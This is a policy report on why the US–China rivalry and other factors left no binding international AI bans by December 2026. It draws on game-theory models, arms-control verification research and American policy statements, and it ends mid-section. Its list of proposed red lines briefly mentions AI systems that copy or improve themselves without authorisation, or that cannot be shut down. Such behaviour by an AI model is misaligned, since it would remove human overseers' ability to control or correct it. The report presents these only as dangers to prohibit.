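# US–China rivalry and the absence of binding international AI prohibitions

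## What was asked for, and what had been agreed by December 2026

In early December 2026 no binding international agreement prohibited any use or behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) worldwide. Governments had discussed the risks of AI at a series of summits, and campaigners had given them until the end of 2026 to agree on a first set of bans. People often attribute the failure to rivalry between the United States and China, arguing that the two countries distrust each other and that each believes whoever holds back will fall behind. There are other serious explanations, and judging between them all requires knowing what the campaigners asked for and what governments did instead.

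A ban of this kind is usually called a red line. It prohibits an AI behaviour or use, such as letting an AI system decide on a nuclear launch, regardless of the benefits. Most safety regulation is weaker. For example, a rule that requires a company to test a model before release still lets the company release it once the tests are done.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

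More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Senior staff of the leading American AI companies signed, including Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, chief information security officer of Anthropic. Signatories in China include the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese model developer Z.ai also signed. The list is decent evidence that experts in both countries can agree, but because none of these signatories spoke for a government, it is very little evidence of what Washington or Beijing would accept.

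The organisers did not endorse any particular ban. They left the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats, and offered examples of limits that they thought could win broad agreement. Some concern uses, meaning what people may do with AI:

- giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons or take other critical command decisions
- deploying weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability
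- social scoring (rating people on their conduct) and mass surveillance
- deploying systems that lead users to think they are dealing with a human being
- generating child sexual abuse material, or enabling hidden or manipulative interactions with minors
- manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts

Others concern behaviours, meaning what the systems themselves can do:

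- releasing, without control, AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure by cyberattack
- deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction
- developing systems that can copy themselves, or significantly improve themselves, without explicit human authorisation
- developing systems that nobody can shut down immediately if humans lose control of them

The division between uses and behaviours is loose, since helping someone make a nerve agent seems to be as much a use as a behaviour, but the bans on the list would have very different strategic effects. Banning AI systems that pose as human would do little to weaken any army, while banning self-improving systems would restrict AI research, where AI systems that are better at programming could speed up further progress. If rivalry is what stops governments from agreeing, it should be a much greater obstacle to a ban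 on self-improving systems than to a ban on systems that pose as human.

In the campaign's first six months, its organisers held six workshops in five countries. By their own account, the same areas of danger came up each time: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and threats to child safety. Even if this is accurate, agreeing on which areas are dangerous falls well short of agreeing on what to forbid in them.

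The call demands an agreement, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. In their answers to common questions, however, the organisers describe a more modest step for the same date. Either the General Assembly would take up a resolution that welcomed the red lines and invited negotiations, or a group of willing ministers would issue a joint statement launching negotiations on a binding treaty. This lower standard makes it fairer to ask why the campaign failed, since few people would expect a finished, enforceable treaty in fifteen months.

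### Binding agreements, political commitments and regional law

A binding agreement, usually a treaty, creates obligations under international law. Negotiators settle a text and governments sign it. Each state then ratifies it, formally consenting to be bound, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it. A government that has only signed has declared an intention to be bound but does not yet have to comply with the terms.

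A political commitment, such as a summit declaration or joint statement, is a public promise between governments that has no legal force, though breaking it may embarrass a government. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI that includes a call to prohibit social scoring and mass surveillance. The organisers of the Global Call count it among the red lines that already exist, but it is a statement of principle and does not oblige any government to ban anything.

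Regional law is binding within its own territory. The European Union's AI Act bans applications that legislators classed as an "unacceptable risk" inside the EU, but a developer that sells nothing in Europe can generally ignore those bans.

The nearest thing to a world treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that is separate from the EU and open to cooperation with states outside Europe. CADE Project's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* describes it as the first legally binding treaty specifically about AI. The convention sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, oversight and non-discrimination, but does not list forbidden systems as the Global Call's examples do.

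The Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the Dutch government's treaty register listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026 (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day, and Japan and Canada followed in February 2025. China is not listed. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

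According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so ratifications in November could not have brought it into force by December.

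### What governments did in 2026

The United Nations had two new bodies for AI, neither of which can make binding rules. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council on 24 November that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies all countries with the same evidence and that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives each of them a place in the discussion (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

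The organisers of the Global Call had hoped that the panel would publish a brief on clear and verifiable red lines, and that the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, would produce a document summarising a set of them. The Dialogue met that month, and Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But the brief that the panel released on 22 November was about capacity-building, including the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages.

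At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, gave the figure in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

That same month Norway and Finland led a joint statement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The President of the Republic of Finland published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, with signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. The leaders made three requests:

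- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

The leaders also declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. This was the closest they came to a red line, but it did not prohibit any specific act.

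A day later the count stood at 21 countries and the Commission. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. By 20 November the number of states had risen to 32.

Britain, France and Japan did sign the next text, which came out of a meeting in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States and China did not. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to accountability for everyone in the industry, and to sharing information about serious incidents. The declaration is a political commitment and contains no prohibitions.

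One passage in the Paris promise comes close to the last example on the Global Call's list of red lines. In it, the developers promised to include a way to halt any model they themselves run, even one still in training or used only by their own staff. The red line is stricter because it would bar developers from building any system on which the off switch might not work, while the Paris promise only requires them to install one.

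At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres called on UN member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. He wanted states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so that work would fall to his successor.

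Even if states meet that timetable, they will not have produced what the campaigners wanted. In the Global Issues report, Gill said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," and described it as something countries could use to build up their national arrangements for AI safety. The summit's planners had ruled out a negotiated outcome in advance and left military uses of AI off the agenda.

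Guterres did ask for a binding prohibition in one area, lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human control. He told the Security Council on 24 November that states should urgently launch negotiations on a legally binding instrument. He had made this appeal before and was still asking for talks to begin.

With less than four weeks to go, the campaign had not won its full demand, and neither the September statement nor the Paris Declaration met the lower standard of launching treaty negotiations. The United States and China, the two most powerful AI states, had signed neither text. Still, the UN expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts at Bridgetown. Presidents Trump and Xi had also discussed guardrails for AI at a bilateral summit, even as the Trump administration rejected global governance of the technology.

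### Rivalry, race framing and the meaning of "main obstacle"

People use "US–China competition" to mean two things. *Rivalry* is the actual contest between the two countries for military, economic and technological power. *Race framing* is the belief or claim that AI is a contest one side will win, and that restraint therefore means losing.

People often conflate rivalry between governments with competition between AI companies. On the campaign's page, the organisers write of governments divided by "economic or geopolitical rivalries", while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the signatories, warns of "the current race towards ever more capable and autonomous AI systems". Bengio's phrase could equally describe a race between companies, several of which are in the same city.

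The evidence for rivalry includes export controls, military budgets and the supply of advanced chips, which would matter even if nobody ever used the word "race". The evidence for race framing is in speeches, strategy documents and lobbying. Governments may compete hard for decades and still judge that a particular ban would disadvantage neither of them. And a company that dislikes a proposed safety law at home has a reason to bring up China whether or not the law would affect the competition. The distinction matters in practice because a change of rhetoric will not make prohibitions possible if rivalry itself blocks them, but persuading a few leaders might be enough if the obstacle is race framing.

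The phrase "main obstacle" needs similar care, because rivalry is one of several candidates. Experts disagree about which dangers are real, there is no agreed way to verify compliance, companies and governments have a lot of money at stake, and the campaign allowed only fifteen months.

Rivalry is a *necessary* cause of the failure if governments would have agreed on prohibitions without it. It is a *sufficient* cause if it would have blocked agreement even with every other difficulty solved. It is a *contributing* cause if it lowered the chances of agreement alongside other things, and the main obstacle if removing it would have raised those chances more than removing anything else. In an invented example, the chance of a binding ban by the end of 2026 was 5%, but it would have been 15% if the two countries had been on friendly terms and 30% if the campaign had allowed ten years. Rivalry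 would then have contributed to the failure, but lack of time would have been the larger obstacle.

Some cases can test these claims separately. If a ban threatened neither country's position and governments still failed to adopt it, something other than rivalry probably stopped them, which is evidence that rivalry isn't necessary to block a ban. A treaty between bitter rivals is evidence that rivalry isn't sufficient to block one, and the organisers of the Global Call rely on two from the Cold War, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Rivalry could still contribute in either case. Measuring how much requires checking whether rivals reach agreements more readily when their relations improve, for example, or whether bans fail more often when they would mean giving up a large advantage.

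The September statement offers a little evidence that prohibitions may fail even without rivalry among the states involved. Its first signatories, which include Norway, Kenya and Singapore, are not competing with one another for supremacy in AI. They could have written a prohibition binding themselves, but did not. However, Guterres said at Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies, and the signatories may have seen little point in a ban while the leading AI powers stayed outside it. In that case, the rivalry could have affected them indirectly.

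The campaign's organisers can answer that second reading with the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which a coalition of middle powers and civil-society groups secured although the largest military powers refused to join. The precedent is weaker for frontier AI, though. Almost any army can lay mines, so almost any government had something to give up, whereas few of the September signatories have frontier models to restrain.

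## The security-dilemma account of why no prohibition was agreed

Most of the frontier models that a ban would restrain belong to companies in the United States and China. The best-known explanation of why neither government has accepted a ban is that neither can rely on the other, and no world authority would help one that held back and fell behind. So both governments carry on, even if neither is aggressive and both would prefer a world in which everyone had stopped.

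### How states that only want safety come to threaten each other

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. States have no government above them, so they must protect themselves, but the weapons one state acquires for protection frighten its neighbours, which then acquire more of their own. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) explains why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others.

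The British navy was one of Jervis's examples. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its trade routes open, but such a fleet could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, so other governments had reason to fear it whatever the British intended. Intentions can also change, since leaders cannot bind their successors, which would be a worry for any AI treaty that had to outlast several American presidents.

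Jervis borrowed a story from Rousseau about hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go for the rabbit. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will restrain itself too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Trust can therefore solve an assurance game but not a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because a player certain of the other's restraint would still defect.

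According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence has the advantage over defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. When defence has the advantage, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race gradually ends. The second is whether states can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. For example, a state that builds only fortresses shows that it is peaceful, because fortresses cannot be used to invade a neighbour. When the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise each other, get early warning of aggression, and agree to ban the weapons that are useful for attack.

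Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive measures look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states may still be able to feel safe together |
| **Offensive and defensive measures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and states get warning of it | Doubly stable |

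Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, largely because its leaders wrongly believed that their technology gave attackers a big advantage. Jervis argued that if they had understood their weapons, they would have been living in the doubly stable world. So a mistaken belief about a technology can produce an arms race, just as a correct one can.

### Where AI falls

Different uses of AI are hard to distinguish. In a paper collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas civilian and military AI are deeply intertwined and often do the same thing. For example, a model that finds flaws in its owner's software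 for engineers to repair can find the same flaws in a foreign power grid.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that a "cartel" of leading states and companies should make military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify, rather than try to limit AI itself. In Jervis's terms, they want to move AI from the top row of the table to the bottom one. That might help with autonomous weapons, but it would do less for a ban on self-improving systems, because the danger there comes from a general ability that has no specifically military form.

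Whether AI favours offence is harder to say. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same collection that AI will not enable the most frightening possibility, a single strike that destroys a rival's nuclear forces. Such an attack would be extremely complex and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep systems off any network. Jervis treated secure nuclear forces as equivalent to an advantage for the defence, since any attacker would be destroyed in turn. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that fell behind in AI might lose much of its wealth and influence, but its rival still could not safely invade it. Restraint would then be much less risky than the language of an AI race suggests.

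The defence analyst Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. Even if a disarming strike is not technically feasible, a government may attack first if it thinks its rival is close to being able to carry one out. The situation resembles that of 1914, when governments had misjudged machine guns, and I would not expect today's governments to judge AI more accurately.

Later work complicates Jervis's scheme. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that when defence has the advantage, peaceful and aggressive states alike acquire defensive weapons, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to prove its motives. It can prove them safely only if offence and defence can be told apart and neither has the advantage. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, find that states are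 best off when defence is strong, but that beyond some point a growing offensive advantage makes them better off again. Neither result helps much with AI. As long as outsiders cannot tell protective AI from threatening AI, Washington and Beijing have few ways to show good faith without large concessions.

### A worked example

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to comply with a ban without seeing the other's choice. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each values mutual restraint at 4. Racing while the other holds back is worth 3, because it brings an advantage but leaves some of the danger that the ban would have removed. If both race, each gets 2. A government that holds back alone gets 0.

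Let *p* be the chance that the other government complies. Restraint yields 4 if the other complies and nothing if it does not, so it is worth 4*p* on average. Racing yields 3 if the other complies and 2 if it does not, so it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be greater than 2/3. A government that puts the chance of compliance at 60% will race, even though it likes mutual restraint best. If its rival reasons the same way, both will race and get 2 each, instead of the 4 each would get from mutual restraint.

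Suppose the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would dominate the loser for decades. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint, however confident each side is that the other will hold back. This turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Restraint is easier to justify when a prohibition would take little advantage from the states that accept it. Suppose the lone racer's payoff is again 3, but the payoff for lone restraint rises from 0 to 1.9, so that a government that complies alone is barely worse off than if both had raced. Restraint is then worth 1.9 + 2.1*p*, and it beats racing once *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

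| | Mutual restraint | Racing alone | Mutual racing | Restraint alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly ban, assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Costly ban, prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Low-cost ban | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.9 | 9% |

In an assurance game, a government does better by complying if the probability that its rival will comply is above a threshold of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Here *a* is what the government loses by holding back instead of racing when its rival races, and *b* is what it gains by complying instead of cheating when its rival complies.

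The formula also shows a weakness in the example, which assumes that a ban requiring governments to give up very little is worth as much as one requiring them to give up a lot. Many real bans that require little would also achieve little. If mutual restraint were worth only 2.2, racing alone 2.1, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 1.9, each government would need 50% confidence that the other would comply. A ban that requires little is easy to agree on when its benefits are large compared with what a government would lose if the other side cheated.

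### Relative gains

Rival governments may care about relative gains, meaning what each gains compared with the other, as well as their own payoffs. A deal that makes both countries richer can still look bad to the one that gains less if the other could turn its extra wealth into military power.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this with a rivalry coefficient, ψ. A state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. If ψ is 0, the state ignores its rival's capability, and if ψ is 1, it cares only about the gap between them.

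The same idea can turn the worked example into a prisoner's dilemma without changing the original payoffs. Suppose each government subtracts ψ times the other's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − 4ψ, while racing alone is still worth 3 because the other side gets 0. Once ψ rises above 1/4, racing alone beats mutual restraint, so a fairly mild concern with relative position can destroy an agreement that both governments would otherwise have liked best. The low-cost ban is more robust because cheating on it does the victim little harm, and it holds until ψ reaches about 0.48.

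*Some Simple Economics of AGI* concludes that rivals will cut work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) to the minimum they can get away with. But its security formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both countries, so a state that follows the formula has no reason to slow down. Real governments do have something to fear from such a disaster, so the formula cannot show that they face a prisoner's dilemma.

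### How bad a disaster would have to be

Several recent models of the AI race include the risk of disaster. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two identical countries, exactly one of which will develop AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The countries are likely to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste. If the perceived risks are greater than the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

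Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumption behind the usual case for racing to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, is also a reason not to race. Americans who favor racing tend to assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival facing defeat might go to war to prevent it, and the winner would have a system so powerful that losing control of it could be fatal. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states that put survival first face a trust dilemma, their term for what is essentially an assurance game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also disputes the claim that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does.

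The most detailed attempt to find the dividing line is *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The winner gets a payoff of 1 if there is no catastrophe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which case both states lose *C*. Racing against a rival that has paused improves a state's odds of winning.

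Take two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and expect the winner to take everything. The formulas that Roussel and colleagues derive then give three ranges:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. The catastrophe has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good before either would pause, even alongside the other.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race. This is an assurance game.
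- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state will pause even if the other races.

Most people would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so these thresholds are low if that is the catastrophe. For a serious but recoverable accident, they are high. Two governments that expect different catastrophes could therefore accept the same model and still disagree about which game they are playing.

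Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is rising, and that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to what the Trump administration or the Chinese leadership now believes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

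In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a smaller advantage for the winner lowers all the thresholds.

### Why racers cut corners

The models above treat restraint as all or nothing, but a government can also stay in the race and take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work draws on. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone.

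A successful team gets 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* slightly, it becomes slightly more likely to win, and the value of this is proportional to *se*/μ. It also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, and its probability of winning is 1/*n*. The teams stop lowering their safety levels when the two effects balance, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or stay at full safety if that figure is above 1.

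With μ at 2 and maximum enmity, two teams choose full safety, so there is no risk of disaster. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the risk is 60%. Halving their enmity lowers the risk to 20%. More teams usually means more danger, though Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions in some cases where each team knows only its own capability.

More surprisingly, they find that information can increase the risk. With two teams, the same μ and maximum enmity, the risk rises from zero to 33% if each team knows its own capability, and to 42% if each knows both. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a strong reason to drop its precautions. This result may not apply to treaty verification, which also gives rivals information about each other, because verification mainly requires information about compliance. The model concerns information about capability among teams that have no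 treaty to comply with.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the best-performing state always wins. They add a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance improves a state's odds of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins about 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 98% if it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

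States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are nearly level and abandon caution, or that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger except in highly decisive races, so public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is usually safer than each state knowing only its own. Exchanging information about AI would therefore tend to help the United States and China, unless they are close in capability and a few months' lead would settle the contest.

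*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models rival states that must decide whether to use a technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. The state that is behind waits if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is too far behind to catch up. If they are very hostile and it is within reach of the leader, it gambles on an unsafe version, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Making the technology safer can also backfire, because states may respond by using riskier versions of it.

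A laboratory experiment is consistent with this account. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), anonymous pairs of people played companies competing for technological supremacy over an average of ten rounds, choosing safe or unsafe development in each. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe option. This is modest support at best, because people playing companies in a short game are very different from governments.

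If capable laggards are the problem, the leader might offer them something in return for holding back. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact that needs no outside enforcer, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. When the prize for winning is large, though, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too wide nor too narrow.

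### Why inspection may not solve the problem

Inspection is the obvious remedy for mistrust. In the prisoner's dilemma from the worked example, racing alone yielded 5. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to resume racing on equal terms, cheating yields 5 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 3.5. Complying while the other side cheats now averages 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint, at 4, is again the best outcome, and the confidence needed is back to 2/3. Even inspection that misses half of all cheating therefore makes restraint possible, though still difficult.

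*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that rivals are reluctant to agree to mutual inspections because inspectors may see too much. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

In this model, one state might arm and another monitors it. A deal has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must be good enough that secret arming would probably be caught (the transparency requirement). It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned (the security requirement). No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

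Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict between transparency and security, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. The inspected state can open up until cheating becomes too risky, and it loses nothing by doing so. In their account, arms control therefore fails when the openness needed to cure mistrust is itself dangerous, not because of mistrust alone.

Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence is fairly strong. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, and the great powers limited only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in US–Soviet arms control during the Cold War. The arms races they study account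 for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, though they chose the cases themselves.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what a deal limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning existing material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants. Weapons work is small, quick and easy to disguise, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. Similarly, very large AI data centres are hard to hide, but checking what engineers are training inside one could expose commercial secrets and perhaps military ones. The trade-off is also worse for a state that conceals more of its affairs, which suggests that China would find inspection harder to accept than the United States would.

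Technology might ease the problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices built into AI chips that could help verify how states use the chips. It compares possible agreements by how much a state would improve its chances of winning the race if it broke out first. The paper concludes that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, because a defector would struggle to build a large lead, even though each country would keep its own chips and could defect suddenly. If the devices could confirm compliance without revealing anything else, they would also weaken Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

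Even good inspection may work only for a while. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between a leader and a follower six months behind. In the model, an agreement can last as long as the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout does not exceed either country's gains from cooperating. But both countries keep acquiring computing power during the pause, which shortens the time a cheat would need to reach the frozen frontier. The follower would need 12 months at the start but less than six after two years, and the other side would have to detect the cheating and respond within that time.

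In Gan's main example, cooperation is sustainable for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Closer rivals have less time to react. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan stresses that the inputs are assumptions, so the exact months mean little. Still, even 32 months is well short of the five-year US–China pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's monitoring costs also exclude the secrets that monitoring might reveal, covering only money and effort.

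### What the account predicts

If the security dilemma stopped governments from agreeing, bans that would take away a large military or economic advantage should fail, because a government that complied alone would lose the most from them. Bans that hardly affect the balance of power, such as one on AI systems that pose as human, should succeed first, because accepting them would take little trust.

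The account also predicts that the leader will resist a ban most, since it expects to win and a permanent ban would deny it the gains from winning. A temporary pause could also erode its lead, as Gan's model suggests. If the United States believes it is ahead, it should then be harder to persuade than China. But the formal models give different results. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader with an 88% chance of winning will join a mutual pause however mild the possible catastrophe, while the laggard will join only if the catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. This is because they assume that the leader will still be ahead when the pause ends, so it loses almost nothing by pausing. Which government resists more may thus depend on whether the ban is permanent, and American resistance alone would be weak evidence for the account.

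If this account is right, monitoring should also make agreement easier, especially when it needs no one's permission. Governments should find it easier to limit the number of large data centres, which satellites can photograph, than to limit what happens inside them. They should also agree more readily to rules whose violation would be obvious to the public. Fear of being cheated is unlikely to be the reason if governments reject a ban that is valuable, easy to check and requires them to give up little.

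## How far the race argument decided policy in Washington and Beijing

Officials in both capitals describe AI as a contest, but a government can cite a rival to defend something it would have done anyway. Showing that the race argument decided a policy requires some evidence that the government would otherwise have chosen differently. A decision that hurts the government's own companies is good evidence, since few governments do that without a reason, but a refusal is poor evidence if the government had other sufficient grounds for it.

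By that standard, the race argument clearly produced the American controls on chip exports to China. It had much less to do with Washington's refusals to join international AI agreements in 2025.

### American objections to AI agreements

Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden administration's directive on AI oversight and told his agencies to plan for continued American dominance, as Garekar recounts in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). From then on, some officials cited China as a reason to keep AI free of new rules, while others cited sovereignty or the cost of regulation.

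| Occasion | Reasons that cite China or authoritarian rivals | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-President JD Vance at the Paris AI summit, February 2025 | Partnership with authoritarian regimes is dangerous | Excessive regulation could kill a young industry, and European rules burden American companies |
| America's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The United States is in a race for global dominance and should counter Chinese influence in international bodies | Many international efforts promote burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct |
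| Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, at the UN Security Council, September 2025 | Not his ground for refusing global governance | National sovereignty, and freedom from international bureaucracy |
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, 2026 | The United States must keep its lead and cannot lose an "arms race" | None in these remarks |

The Paris summit provides the weakest evidence that the race argument decided policy. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while China signed. The declaration had no legal force and set no limits on frontier models, so China could not have gained an advantage by cheating on it. Britain also declined, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

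In a speech two days after the launch of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He could have made much the same speech if China had no AI industry, because his objection applies just as much to an agreement among American allies.

The race argument explains only part of the Action Plan. The plan's full title begins with "Winning the Race", and it calls for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, more exports of American AI and stricter enforcement of chip controls. Only the last of these depends on having a rival. Trump already preferred light regulation because he thinks AI is supercharging the American economy, according to Garekar. However, the plan's advice to counter Chinese influence in international bodies could affect prohibitions directly, because governments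 would negotiate them in those bodies.

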